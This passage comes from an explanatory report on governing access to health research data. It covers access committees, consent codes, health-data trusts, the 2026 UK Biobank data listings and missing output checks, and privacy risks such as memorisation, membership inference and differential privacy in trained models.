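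The approval rate does not show that the committee was lax, because applicants could read a dataset's limits before applying, and those whose requests clearly fell outside them had little reason to apply. The figures show that a committee can work quickly when it has a clear written limit to apply, and that much of the reuse was unrelated to the original disease. Method development, the category closest to AI, already made up a quarter of the requests.

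The committee recorded eight incidents in which users broke the conditions of access. Most were procedural and none breached a participant's confidentiality. That is a good record, although it includes only the incidents the committee learned about.

Access decisions can be quick and still involve the public. Our Future Health, a newer British cohort, has participants and members of the public on the board that approves requests (*The Access Board*). It promises to decide within 60 days and to publish a summary of each approved study (*Apply to access the data*). METADAC, which handled access to several British cohort studies, reserved human judgement for the most sensitive combinations of data so that administrators could handle routine requests.

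### Consent codes that software can read

If a committee's main task is to compare a proposal with a written limit, software might do part of it. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health developed the Data Use Ontology, a standard set of codes for this purpose. One code allows general research, another allows only health or medical research, and another restricts use to a named disease. Further codes add conditions, including one that admits only non-profit organisations and another that admits only non-commercial uses. A university working on a company's product would meet the first of these conditions but not the second.

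Someone at the custodian translates the consent form into codes, and the applicant or a staff member does the same for the research proposal. The software then checks whether the proposal falls within the limits set by the consent form.

Moran Cabili and colleagues tested this in 2021 on data held by the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts. They expressed 118 of 123 sets of consent limits and all 52 research proposals in the codes. The software's decisions matched the human committee's in every case.

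The perfect agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the test was small and took place at one institution. People had also already done the difficult part, deciding which codes described each form and each proposal, so the comparison itself was simple. Still, the result suggests that committees spend time on routine matching that a computer could do, and handing over that work would give them more time for unusual requests.

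The codes would help least with the invented cohort. Its consent form allows health research, which has a code, but the developer's proposal also covers uses outside health, so someone has to choose how to describe it. If the developer mentioned only medical answers, the software would find a match and approve the request. A code for non-commercial use would lead to a clear refusal, but the university could apply one only if the consent form or its own policy had set that limit.

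### Health-data trusts in law and in name

Some custodians have tried to give the people whose data they hold a larger say in decisions. A health-data trust, broadly, is a separate body that decides on data use in those people's interest. Two British examples are PIONEER, which holds records of emergency and other acute care in Birmingham, and INSIGHT, which holds eye scans and related records and whose lead hospital is Moorfields in London. Both began in a government-funded programme that HDR UK ran, and both accept requests from companies. Patients did not individually consent to this use of their routine records, so the case for involving the public was strong.

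At PIONEER, a Data Trust Committee made up of members of the public reviews every request and advises whether the hub should support it, before anyone receives a licence. INSIGHT has a Data Trust Advisory Board of lay members and specialists. In both hubs, the hospitals remain legally responsible for the data and make the final decision.

| Body | Members | Power | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
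| UK Biobank Access Committee | Board members, sometimes outsiders | Decides | A charitable company |
| Our Future Health Access Board | Experts, participants and public | Decides | A charitable company |
| PIONEER Data Trust Committee | Public | Advises | NHS hospital trust |
| INSIGHT Data Trust Advisory Board | Public and specialists | Advises | NHS hospital trust |

None of these is a trust in the legal sense. In English law, trustees hold property or rights for the benefit of others, and courts can enforce their duty to put those people's interests before their own. Members of an advisory board owe no such duty to patients, who could not sue them for recommending a bad project. NHS hospital trusts are public corporations created under statute, not legal trusts. UK Biobank's directors have enforceable duties to pursue the charity's purposes, but these are not duties to each participant.

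In 2003 David and Richard Winickoff suggested that a charitable trust should hold a biobank's samples, with donors advising the trustees. In 2019 Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people could pool their data rights and appoint a trustee to exercise them. English law does not clearly treat information as property, so a trust would probably have to hold something other than the information itself, such as database rights, contracts or the samples.

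The legal form would matter most when an institution changes hands. A trustee's creditors generally cannot claim what the trustee holds for others, so a trust might have protected 23andMe's customers better than the winning bidder's promises. For everyday requests, the power to refuse probably matters more than the legal label. Our Future Health's board, whose members include participants, can turn a company down even though it has no "trust" in its name. PIONEER's lay committee does have "trust" in its name but can only recommend refusal, though a hospital would have to justify overruling its own public panel in a company's favor.

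### Stated purposes and later uses

Committees are fairly good at judging a request's stated purpose. They can tell whether it is medical, whether the consent covers it and whether the applicant is a real institution. The dbGaP record and the Broad test both suggest that committees do this consistently when the limits are clear. In the insurers dispute, however, the committee judged the research and paid too little attention to the product.

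Access committees are much worse at tracking how data is used after approval than at assessing requests. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee acknowledges that some researchers have used data for purposes other than the approved one. Some of these uses were still health research in the public interest, while others were not health research at all. In some cases, the use may have been legitimate in the researcher's own country but contrary to the transfer agreement.

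UK Biobank checks whether institutions keep to their access agreements. Institutions report every year and declare that they are complying. Staff compare publications and patents with the approved scope, and check whether the authors were on the project's list. These checks are sensible for academics, who publish their work. They are less useful when a company uses the data to improve an internal model, because there may be no paper or patent to compare, and the company makes the annual declaration itself.

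*Data Access Governance* finds the same weakness more generally. Committees without dedicated funds struggle to monitor users, and often their only direct sanction is to refuse further access. The chapter adds that nobody has really tested whether access agreements can be enforced across borders.

A biobank's approval records show whom it has approved, but they cannot rule out that someone else has the data. Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that 'race science' group accessed data* (2024) describes a *Guardian* report on undercover footage in which members of a fringe network said they had obtained a large amount of UK Biobank's data. UK Biobank replied that it had never approved any of the people named. To show that nobody else had the data, it also said that a specialist search of the internet had found nothing of concern and that technical details in the transcript cast doubt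 on the claim.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude that review before access is not enough. They would keep it and add proportionate checks for as long as the data are in use. That seems right, but it is expensive, and a committee that meets four times a year could not do it alone.

The university's access committee could handle the frontier developer's original request reasonably well. Staff would see that it was unusual and refer it to the committee's members, who could refuse because health is only one of the model's thousands of uses. A narrower request, such as a published study of whether the cohort's records improve a model's diagnoses, would be harder to handle. Most committees would approve it, but they could influence whether the developer later put the improved model into its products only if their approval included a condition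 on such use.

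## What happens to data after approval: the UK Biobank listings of 2026

Every institution with an approved UK Biobank project agrees not to sell the data, yet in April 2026 people in China offered participants' records for sale. The charity's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's report on 4 June. The report records in unusual detail how much a large custodian knew about its data after researchers had received them.

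### A tip-off from a researcher

On 14 April an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for sales between individuals. Over the next three days staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most sellers offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that researchers had already made public. Three appeared to be selling participant-level data.

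Staff approached one of the three as a potential buyer, and the seller sent screenshots. A contractor also obtained files connected with five listings. Four of the files contained public statistics and one contained participants' records. UK Biobank could trace records to projects by checking them against its own systems, for instance by looking up which project had received the code numbers in a screenshot. By 17 April it had written to three institutions.

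Detection worked much less well than tracing. UK Biobank already paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but neither the company nor UK Biobank's own checks had found any of the listings. An independent risk expert who advised the Committee thought that UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the email. Staff found the other two sellers only because they then knew where to look, so there may have been more than three.

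Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments became involved. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Collins, its chief executive, told participants that the charity had heard this from others, without naming them. The claim is hard to confirm because sellers on Xianyu send data files outside the platform, for example through a cloud drive. Sellers also still have the files after their listings are removed.

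### Borrowed accounts and relabelled files

One seller advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank traced the records to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The researcher in charge said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's account, exported the data and advertised them. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing, saying that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

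UK Biobank checks researchers before registering them, but the people who reportedly advertised these data had never been through those checks. Once logged in, they still had to get the records off the platform. By August 2024 UK Biobank had marked every file it supplied there as non-downloadable. The platform still let researchers download files they had created, because they needed to take out their own results, such as tables for a journal article.

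The Committee believes that in all three cases someone altered a file of participants' records and then exported it as if it were results. UK Biobank's rules forbade this, and researchers had to complete training before they could use the platform. But neither people nor software checked the contents of files as they were exported. The company that runs the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

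The listing linked to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital included a screenshot from the seller showing code numbers that UK Biobank had issued to a project the hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The project's lead researcher contacted the seller, obtained details of the dataset and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank confirmed that it had supplied that dataset to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's code numbers ended up in the advert. UK Biobank banned both hospitals in the Beijing project but may reconsider when its investigation ends.

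On 25 April another anonymous informant reported MUMDATA, a Chinese business that offers training in medical data analysis. UK Biobank could not link the informant's sample to a project, but it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University and asked the university to explain.

### How far to trust the investigation

Most of this account comes from the institutions whose projects were involved. The Committee acknowledges that it had little opportunity to verify what those institutions told UK Biobank, that it does not know the sellers' identities or motives, and that its understanding may change.

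The Second Xiangya Hospital's project had been running for several years and also held data that researchers had downloaded under older rules, so a copy could have left the hospital without anyone misusing the platform. The platform's logs might settle the matter, but they may be incomplete, and UK Biobank had only begun to review them by June.

The Committee was not fully independent either. One member chaired the Access Committee, and UK Biobank's general counsel acted as secretary, so people responsible for the access rules helped judge them. The Committee interviewed the executive team and two participants whom a staff member had chosen. Still, it published figures that reflect badly on the charity, and those are probably the most reliable part of its report.

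The ICO, which opened two enquiries in April, could provide an outside judgement. In one, it questioned UK Biobank, which had reported the incident on 17 April. The other concerns whether someone outside UK Biobank broke section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the controller's consent. The offence applies only to personal data, so the ICO must at least think it possible that records without names still count as personal. The Committee recorded no outcome from either enquiry, and it is unclear whether the ICO has reached one since.

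### The missing output check

People inside and outside UK Biobank knew before the listings appeared that its platform had no output check. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed that GP records would not be available on the platform until it had one. UK Biobank told doctors that a government notice in February 2026 had cleared the way for NHS England to share coded GP records with it, but the condition still applied. The platform already held other coded health records without an output check. In March, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as "seemingly without output checking".

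UK Biobank nevertheless claimed to follow the Five Safes. Under "safe outputs", the Committee lists the review of researchers' publications, but that review cannot stop anyone from exporting a file.

Labour was the obstacle to checking every file by hand, which UK Biobank estimated would take more than 80 full-time staff. It had 28,582 researchers to email when it closed the platform, or about 350 for each checker.

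The work is also hard because results and records can look alike. A genome-wide study legitimately produces millions of rows of results, while a table with a few facts about each of 500,000 people may be a much smaller file. This is a weakness in the stopgap Collins announced on 23 April, a strict limit on the size of files researchers could take out. The Committee ruled out reopening the platform until a check on the files' contents was in place.

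UK Biobank had already decided to automate the check. It consulted possible suppliers in September 2025 and advertised for a company to build the "decision engine" in February 2026, two months before the tip-off (*UK Biobank's "Airlock" Output Checking System (2026)*). This software will use AI to judge whether a file contains participant-level records while a separate system holds the file.

Collins told participants in April that the automated system should be ready around the end of 2026, but the expected date has since moved. The Committee's summary gives early 2027, and its detailed timetable puts completion between April and June 2027.

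The Committee expects an output check to make a repeat of the incident impossible. That seems too strong, because checking files does not stop a researcher from lending a password, and anyone at the screen can still read the data. But the check would make it much harder to remove records on half a million people.

### Copies outside the platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, downloads were the usual way to share research data, although UK Biobank never offered whole genomes for download. Output checks cannot cover the copies that researchers made before the platform became the default in 2024.

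The Committee's figures show how much data had left by then.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Projects that received downloads, 2012 to mid-2024 | More than 4,000 |
| Institutions that UK Biobank allowed to download data | 1,500 |
| Institutions with expired contracts that had not confirmed deletion | 700 |
| Projects still holding copies in mid-2024 | 3,000 |
| Projects still holding copies in April 2026 | 1,200 |
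| Institutions with exemptions from the platform rule | 200 |

A project can involve several institutions, each with its own contract, so the rows do not add up to a total. The 1,200 remaining projects are due to finish by April 2027, and most exemptions run to the end of 2026.

The 700 institutions are the most worrying group. Some have probably deleted the data without filing the paperwork, but UK Biobank cannot tell which. It had reminded them, and their duty to delete continues after the contract ends. In the House of Lords on 28 April, Lord Tarassenko, who had deleted his own team's copy, asked for a rough estimate of how many lead researchers had not complied. The minister, Lord Vallance, gave no number, according to Parallel Parliament. He said that UK Biobank was contacting every institution again and would give no further access to those that could not prove deletion.

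Deletion is difficult to prove because an institution can show that a particular folder is empty but not that nobody made another copy. The Committee recommended auditing a risk-based sample of institutions, which the transfer agreement already allows. Audits should at least identify institutions that never looked for other copies.

#### Records in public code

Other data became public by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and many researchers post it on GitHub, a website for sharing software. If a researcher uploads a whole project folder, it can include participants' records. Anyone could then copy the records before UK Biobank notices.

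In March 2026, medConfidential's *consolidated biobank questions* (2026) argued that UK Biobank had lost control of its dataset. It said the charity had no effective way to contact researchers who had published records and was sending legal takedown requests to the hosting companies instead. Lord Tarassenko said contact is hard partly because researchers change jobs, and their former institution may not know what remains in their personal GitHub accounts.

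UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* gave researchers until 30 April 2026 to review their old code and register their accounts. They must also run a checking tool before posting anything new. Every day, automated tools search GitHub and similar sites for material related to UK Biobank. One program scans the full history of each file for patterns such as participants' code numbers. AI agents then read the project's description and files to judge whether the records are real. UK Biobank says it finds exposed records within 24 hours and threatens offenders with permanent bans.

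This improves monitoring, although it covers websites where researchers publish their work and would not have found the adverts on Xianyu. Lord Vallance told the Lords that leaks through GitHub would be impossible in future because researchers could no longer download the data. But UK Biobank warns in its policy that scripts written for the platform can also carry participants' data into public code, so the problem will remain until output checks are working and researchers have deleted the old copies.

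### Could someone recognise a participant?

UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant from its data without that person's help. The Committee mentions one example, reported by the *Guardian*, in which the participant cooperated.

To prevent re-identification, UK Biobank does not give researchers participants' names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers. It also withholds rare occupations, unedited clinical notes and the hospital that admitted each person, and it normally blurs the face in brain scans. It gives locations only on request, usually to the nearest kilometre or a small district, and to the nearest ten kilometres where few people live. Lord Tarassenko, a participant, told the Lords that he considered the risk of re-identification very low.

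The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who recognised a neighbour in the data would have little reason to tell UK Biobank, and the charity cannot watch what people do with downloaded copies. It had even missed adverts on a public website. The Committee's report nevertheless uses this absence to give a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years, which can only cover cases that came to light.

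Elsewhere the Committee accepts that a motivated person could identify a participant, though not easily, by combining the records with other public information. It finds that research on this risk lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" and that studies measure the risk in many ways. It wants UK Biobank and other research resources to commission a proper analysis that covers rare diseases, remote addresses, participants' posts on social media and the latest AI models. The Committee also suspects that users could prompt a model trained on the records to reproduce them. These points are hard to reconcile with the chair's covering letter, which assures participants that researchers receive no indirectly identifiable information.

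Each person's genetic sequence is unique, but someone can use it to find a name only if they have a matching sequence with the name attached. Few university laboratories have a large collection of named sequences, while a company that sells home DNA tests has millions.

It seems unlikely that anyone could identify most of the cohort from the records in the listings. It is much more plausible that someone who already knew several facts about a particular participant could find that person's record. The Committee's evidence does not support a numerical estimate for either.

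Some participants will object even if nobody can identify them, as the Havasupai did. Inoue and Viberg Johansson question whether telling people that their data were de-identified is an adequate answer when they never expected the data to appear on a commercial website.

### What has reopened

UK Biobank suspended the platform on the morning of 23 April and at first told researchers to expect it back in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased return from September on these terms:

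- At first, researchers can work on the platform but cannot take any results off it.
- Later in 2026, staff will check files by hand, with limited capacity.
- By early 2027, the automated system should allow researchers to take out all their results.
- Only researchers and institutions that are up to date with training, annual reports and deletion can return.

These terms are slightly looser than the Committee's position, because they let the platform reopen before the output check exists as long as no results leave it. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds two conditions that researchers cannot influence. Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, and the bodies that supply health records must approve. UK Biobank is also restricting what researchers can upload from untrusted sources.

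The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October, Collins said that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national health-data bodies. The Chinese news organisation Caixin reported this three weeks later in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), adding that the charity would vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly, including how well they manage data. The University of Manchester's notice of 26 November described the dataset as reopening, but it is unclear whether any researchers had regained access by early December.

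The deletion rule gives UK Biobank a new way to get old copies of its data deleted. A university that wants to resume one project must first account for the data from all its finished ones. This should work well on institutions that still want access, but those that no longer want it have no such incentive to comply.

On 23 April, the minister promised the Commons new guidance on the control of data from research studies (Hansard, 2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) followed on 2 July. It relies on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework when the data leaked, so much will depend on how strictly compliance is checked.

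### Control after approval, and its price

Inoue and Viberg Johansson want checks to continue after approval, and would give custodians audit logs, reports on use, controlled release of results and the power to suspend access during an investigation. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre attributed the problem to a "structural vulnerability that was built on trust" and thought the solution was to keep participants' data on the platform. The listings support the argument but also show that a platform is not enough by itself, since the exports apparently came from the platform almost two years after it became the default.

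The way UK Biobank was organised was part of the problem. Its board learned of the listings a week after the email, and its participants two days after that, many of them from the news. The Committee found that people who heard from the media first were the most upset, which may explain some of the 158 withdrawals. The Committee recommended that a standing committee of the board be told of any such incident within 24 hours.

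Tighter control has disrupted research. The closure interrupted running analyses, and researchers wrote to UK Biobank about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded work at risk. Collins extended every project by six months. UK Biobank has also paused new data releases until the first half of 2027, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). Nearly all of these researchers had done nothing wrong, and patients who might benefit from their work will wait longer.

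Strict rules can also backfire. Inoue and Viberg Johansson warn that researchers who find a system slow or awkward may store files locally or share them informally. In 2024, medical imaging scientists objected that UK Biobank's platform lacked the tools they needed, and the charity openly created exemptions that let about 200 institutions keep their own copies. A platform that suited image analysis from the start might have protected the data better than a stricter rule.

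The suspension shows how much a data holder's control depends on where the data are. UK Biobank could shut out every user of its platform in a morning, just as NHS England could pause Foresight, but the roughly 1,200 projects with downloaded data still had their copies. If the university with the invented cohort let the frontier developer train on its own machines, the developer would also have a copy, and the university could do little more than write to it.

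## What a trained model can reveal, and what custodians allow to leave

In its smaller request, the frontier developer asked for the weights of a health model that university researchers had trained on the invented cohort. No record would leave the university, so the university's answer would depend on how much the developer could learn about participants from the weights. Computer scientists can test for this, but a reassuring result is harder to interpret than an alarming one. Custodians have also written rules on releasing models, and the university would reach quite different answers under three of them.

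### Memorisation, membership inference and extraction

A model memorises when it retains details of particular training records as well as the patterns that many records share. A model that can fill in the dates of a single patient's unusual operations, for example, has probably memorised that patient's record, whereas predicting insulin after a diagnosis of diabetes requires only a common medical pattern. Large models can store more of these details, and small datasets make the problem worse. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that training on small hospital cohorts often leads to heavy memorisation. A common warning sign is much better performance on the training data than on new patients.

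Researchers usually look for memorisation by attacking the model. In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record, or something close to it, and tries to tell whether that record was in the training data. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on. The attacker can train substitutes for the target model, called shadow models, on other data and compare their confidence on records they were and were not trained on. The attacker then uses that comparison to judge whether the target model's confidence on the person's record suggests it was in the training data.

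In extraction, the attacker gets the model to produce training content they did not already have. This is usually the more serious attack, because it can reveal the record itself.

*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out that if a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, proof that someone's record was included reveals a diagnosis. The invented cohort comes from the general population, so inclusion reveals much less. That would change if the university trained a model only on participants with a psychiatric illness.

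### What a match is worth

Researchers describe a membership attack by its hit rate, the share of members it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags.

Suppose an attacker has health details for 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the cohort, and tests each for membership with a hit rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The test flags 5 of the 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 others, so only about one flagged person in three is a member. It misses the other 95 members.

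The attack's hit rate is 50 times its false-alarm rate, so a match multiplies the odds that a person is a member by 50. Before the attack, each person on the list had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a member. A match raises that to about one in three, which is still poor proof. The chance after a match also depends on what share of the attacker's starting list are members.

| Members among 10,000 people tested | True matches | False matches | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
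|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 5 | 98% |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. Someone who can make a better list, for instance from social media posts about taking part in the study, learns far more from the same weights.

The 5 per cent is also an average, and a participant with a very unusual record might be much easier to detect. If the attack caught that person's record 90 per cent of the time at the same false-alarm rate, a match would be right about nine times in ten, even on the first list. Researchers therefore usually report the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate instead of overall accuracy, which could be close to chance even if a few people were badly exposed. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that this measure also fits the GDPR's concern with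 means "reasonably likely" to single someone out.

### Experiments on health and genomic models

The review *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (March 2025) reported that nobody had yet tried membership attacks on genomic language models, which learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Such attacks had already worked on clinical language models, and patients with rare diseases were at greater risk.

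Several groups have since tested genomic models. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract training data from Evo 2, an openly released model that continues a DNA sequence letter by letter. They used the 7-billion-parameter version and DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry.

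The attacker in this experiment could only send prompts and read the answers. The researchers prompted the model with sequences of 300 or 500 DNA letters, had it generate up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters for each, and looked for groups of nearly identical continuations. A model that keeps producing the same long sequence may have memorised it. The researchers then compared these groups with training sequences that they had kept out of the attack.

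Over 304 runs they found 888 such groups, and 85 (9.6 per cent) matched a training sequence for at least 500 letters, some for the full 5,000. Stricter filters, including one that required the sequence to match only one training record, left 22 recoveries.

Some of those 22 may not be cases of memorisation, because related organisms share long stretches of DNA and a model might produce one organism's sequence after learning the pattern from its relatives. The researchers therefore discarded matches that were nearly identical to sequences in the attacker's own collection. Eleven remained when they set the limit at 99 per cent similarity, and four at 98 per cent. Those four are the strongest evidence, and they came from only two regions of DNA.

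The experiment shows that someone using only prompts can recover long training sequences, but not that anyone can recover a person's genome. The DNA was microbial and already public. Any two people's DNA is also almost identical, so a long sequence that matched one participant would usually match many others, and an attacker would need to recover the rare differences.

*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) uses artificial sequences to avoid the problem of relatedness. As Mao and colleagues describe it, the researchers inserted random 64-letter sequences, known as canaries, into small training sets, repeating some more often than others. They then tested whether the models could complete each canary from its opening letters. A random sequence has no relatives, so a model that completes one must have memorised it. The design suits studying how repetition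 affects memorisation, which matters for cohort studies that measure the same people many times. But canaries are unlike real genomes, so the results do not directly measure the risk to participants.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for models trained on de-identified hospital records and applies them to a publicly available one. The tests examine both the model's internal representations of patients and what it generates. They aim to distinguish the general medical knowledge a good model should have from memorisation that could compromise a patient's privacy. Judging memorisation by its risk to privacy is sensible because an attacker who must supply most of a patient's record to obtain the rest gains little, while one who can get an HIV diagnosis from an age and a postcode gains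 a great deal.

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found limited but measurable leakage from Llemr, a model that answers questions about clinical records. Its attacks separated the model's training data from other data only slightly.

Averages like that one can hide a high risk to some patients. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that earlier work by Knolle and colleagues showed that a model's prediction for a record can shift substantially when the record is in its training data. For some patients, the shift is large enough for an attacker to infer almost perfectly whether their records were used in training.

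*Memorisation bias in medical AI* found that the shift in predictions also affects later records from the same patient, including some made after the patient's health had changed. The model seems in some cases to rely on features of the person instead of the disease. A volunteer whose old scans helped train a diagnostic model could therefore receive a worse diagnosis from it years later, even with no attacker involved. The study measured shifts in predictions, not misdiagnoses, so how often this harms anyone is unknown. But a hospital using a model trained on its own patients may serve them less well than it serves new patients, and no privacy test would reveal this.

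### What differential privacy guarantees

Attack tests can find leakage but cannot rule it out. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on leakage that holds against any attacker, including one using a method nobody has invented yet.

The idea is to compare two training runs, one on the full dataset D and one on D′, the same dataset without one person. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many possible models. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

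Pr[trained on D, the model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[trained on D′, the model is in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far one person's data can change the odds, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure.

To achieve this, developers usually cap how much any one record can change the weights at each training step, then add random noise to hide what remains of its influence.

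Under this limit, a membership attack's hit rate cannot exceed e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε at 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the hit rate is at most about 0.27 per cent. An attacker testing the list of 10,000 people, 100 of them members, would find a member in fewer than one in three attempts and collect about ten false matches each time. With ε at 4, the limit rises to about 5.5 per cent, which would allow the attack in the example. With ε at 8, it rules out almost nothing, although real attacks usually achieve much less than the limit allows. A custodian who is told that a model is differentially private should therefore ask for the value of ε.

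The custodian should also ask whose data the guarantee covers. If it covers each record separately and a participant has contributed 20 hospital visits, it protects each visit but not the participant as a whole. In the invented cohort, even a guarantee for each participant might not cover a sister whom several relatives describe in their interviews.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Noise that barely affects what a model learns about common conditions can keep it from learning about a disease that only 40 participants have. Those patients are often the easiest to identify, so protecting them conflicts with learning from them. Training also takes more computing power.

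Differential privacy can protect training data without making a model much less useful. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) trained language models to generate artificial profiles of genetic mutations. Larger models memorised more and were easier to attack. Differential privacy made the models harder to attack and more useful, apparently because it kept them from fitting the training data too closely. The training set was modest, so the result may not hold for a model with billions of parameters.

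Differential privacy does not hide what a model learns about people in general. If a model learns from the cohort that a certain combination of habits predicts early dementia, anyone can apply that finding to a participant, just as they could if the participant had never joined. Differential privacy would not have addressed the Havasupai's complaint about research on their origins.

### Checking a model before it leaves

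Staff at secure research environments know how to check tables and graphs but are less familiar with models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) cites a recent study of British environments that found a shortage of both the understanding and the tools needed to check machine-learning outputs. The paper adds that the ICO recognises the risk but offers general advice rather than practical tools.

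Two publicly funded British projects have tried to fill this gap. GRAIMATTER published draft recommendations in 2022 on how environments should guard against disclosure when they release trained models. SACRO followed with software that helps staff check research outputs, including a toolkit that runs attacks on a model and reports the results. The later study of tree-based models, a common type built from chains of yes-or-no questions, proposes starting with checks that need little computation, so that staff run computationally demanding attacks only on models that look risky.

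Some checks don't require attacking the model. A trained support vector machine, a widely used kind of classifier, contains some of its training records, so releasing it can release those participants' data even if it does well on a membership test.

For other models, staff have to interpret the result of an attack. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* why a failed attack proves little. For example, a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand would produce about one flag by chance when run on 1,000 training records, and two or three more would not stand out. The test could therefore miss leakage that affects several people in every thousand, or several hundred in the invented cohort of 100,000.

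One proposal is to treat tests for leakage from trained models like laboratory tests. A test's designer would first try it on models with known leakage, then report the smallest amount it can detect, its bias and its uncertainty. European law already requires this kind of evidence for diagnostic kits. The proposal seems right, because a custodian who is told only that an attack failed cannot know whether the model is safe or the test was too weak.

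One remaining practical problem is that a fair test needs non-members who resemble the members. Mao and colleagues cite research showing that differences between the two groups can make an attack look more effective than it is. The university could solve this by setting aside a random group of participants before training, but it can't do so afterwards.

The other is that results pooled over thousands of records are weak evidence about any one person. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model, finds no significant leakage and releases it. Someone then withdraws consent and asks for erasure. The earlier test had little power to detect leakage about that individual, and if the company has since deleted the training data, nobody can repeat the comparison. A biobank that lets volunteers withdraw would face this problem regularly.

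### When European regulators call a model anonymous

In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), EU regulators rejected the argument that an AI model trained on personal data is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting training data about individuals directly from it or obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, taking account of all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case from the developer's documentation, which may include the results of attacks on the model.

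In July 2026 the EDPB published a wider draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* (2026). Under these guidelines, as under the Omnibus draft, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it.

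For a model, inference is the main concern, and the draft test is close to the idea behind differential privacy. Regulators would ask whether someone could draw the same conclusion about a person from a model trained without that person's data. If so, the conclusion comes from the population, and the model has not revealed anything about the individual. Brännvall and colleagues stress that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person, yet the draft does not explain how to design a test or how much weight to give its result.

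The university's answer could depend on who receives the weights. It would have to consider the developer's substantial means of identifying people. If the developer planned to release the model openly, it would also have to consider what anyone might do with the model.

### Three custodians' rules

Researchers already ask to take trained models out, so custodians cannot wait for regulators to settle this. UK Biobank, NIH and UK LLC have each adopted a different rule.

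| | UK Biobank | NIH | UK LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model trained on participant-level data | Generative models trained on controlled-access human genomic data | Any AI model |
| May the model leave? | Yes, unless it could reproduce or replace the data | Only to collaborators whom NIH has approved | No |
| When the project ends | Researcher keeps the model and returns the parameters | Researcher must delete the model or renew the project | Model stays in the environment |
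| Who judges the risk? | The researcher | NIH | UK LLC |

#### UK Biobank

UK Biobank lets researchers share a trained model unless it could reproduce participants' data, generate equivalent data, including synthetic data, or otherwise substitute for access to the records. When researchers return a model's parameters to UK Biobank, it can offer them to other approved researchers.

Much would depend on the kind of model the university had trained. A model that only estimates the risk of heart disease could probably pass. One that writes plausible patient histories, as Foresight does, would have trouble complying with the ban on synthetic records, since it was built to produce them. So would a model that had learned to generate interviews like those in the cohort.

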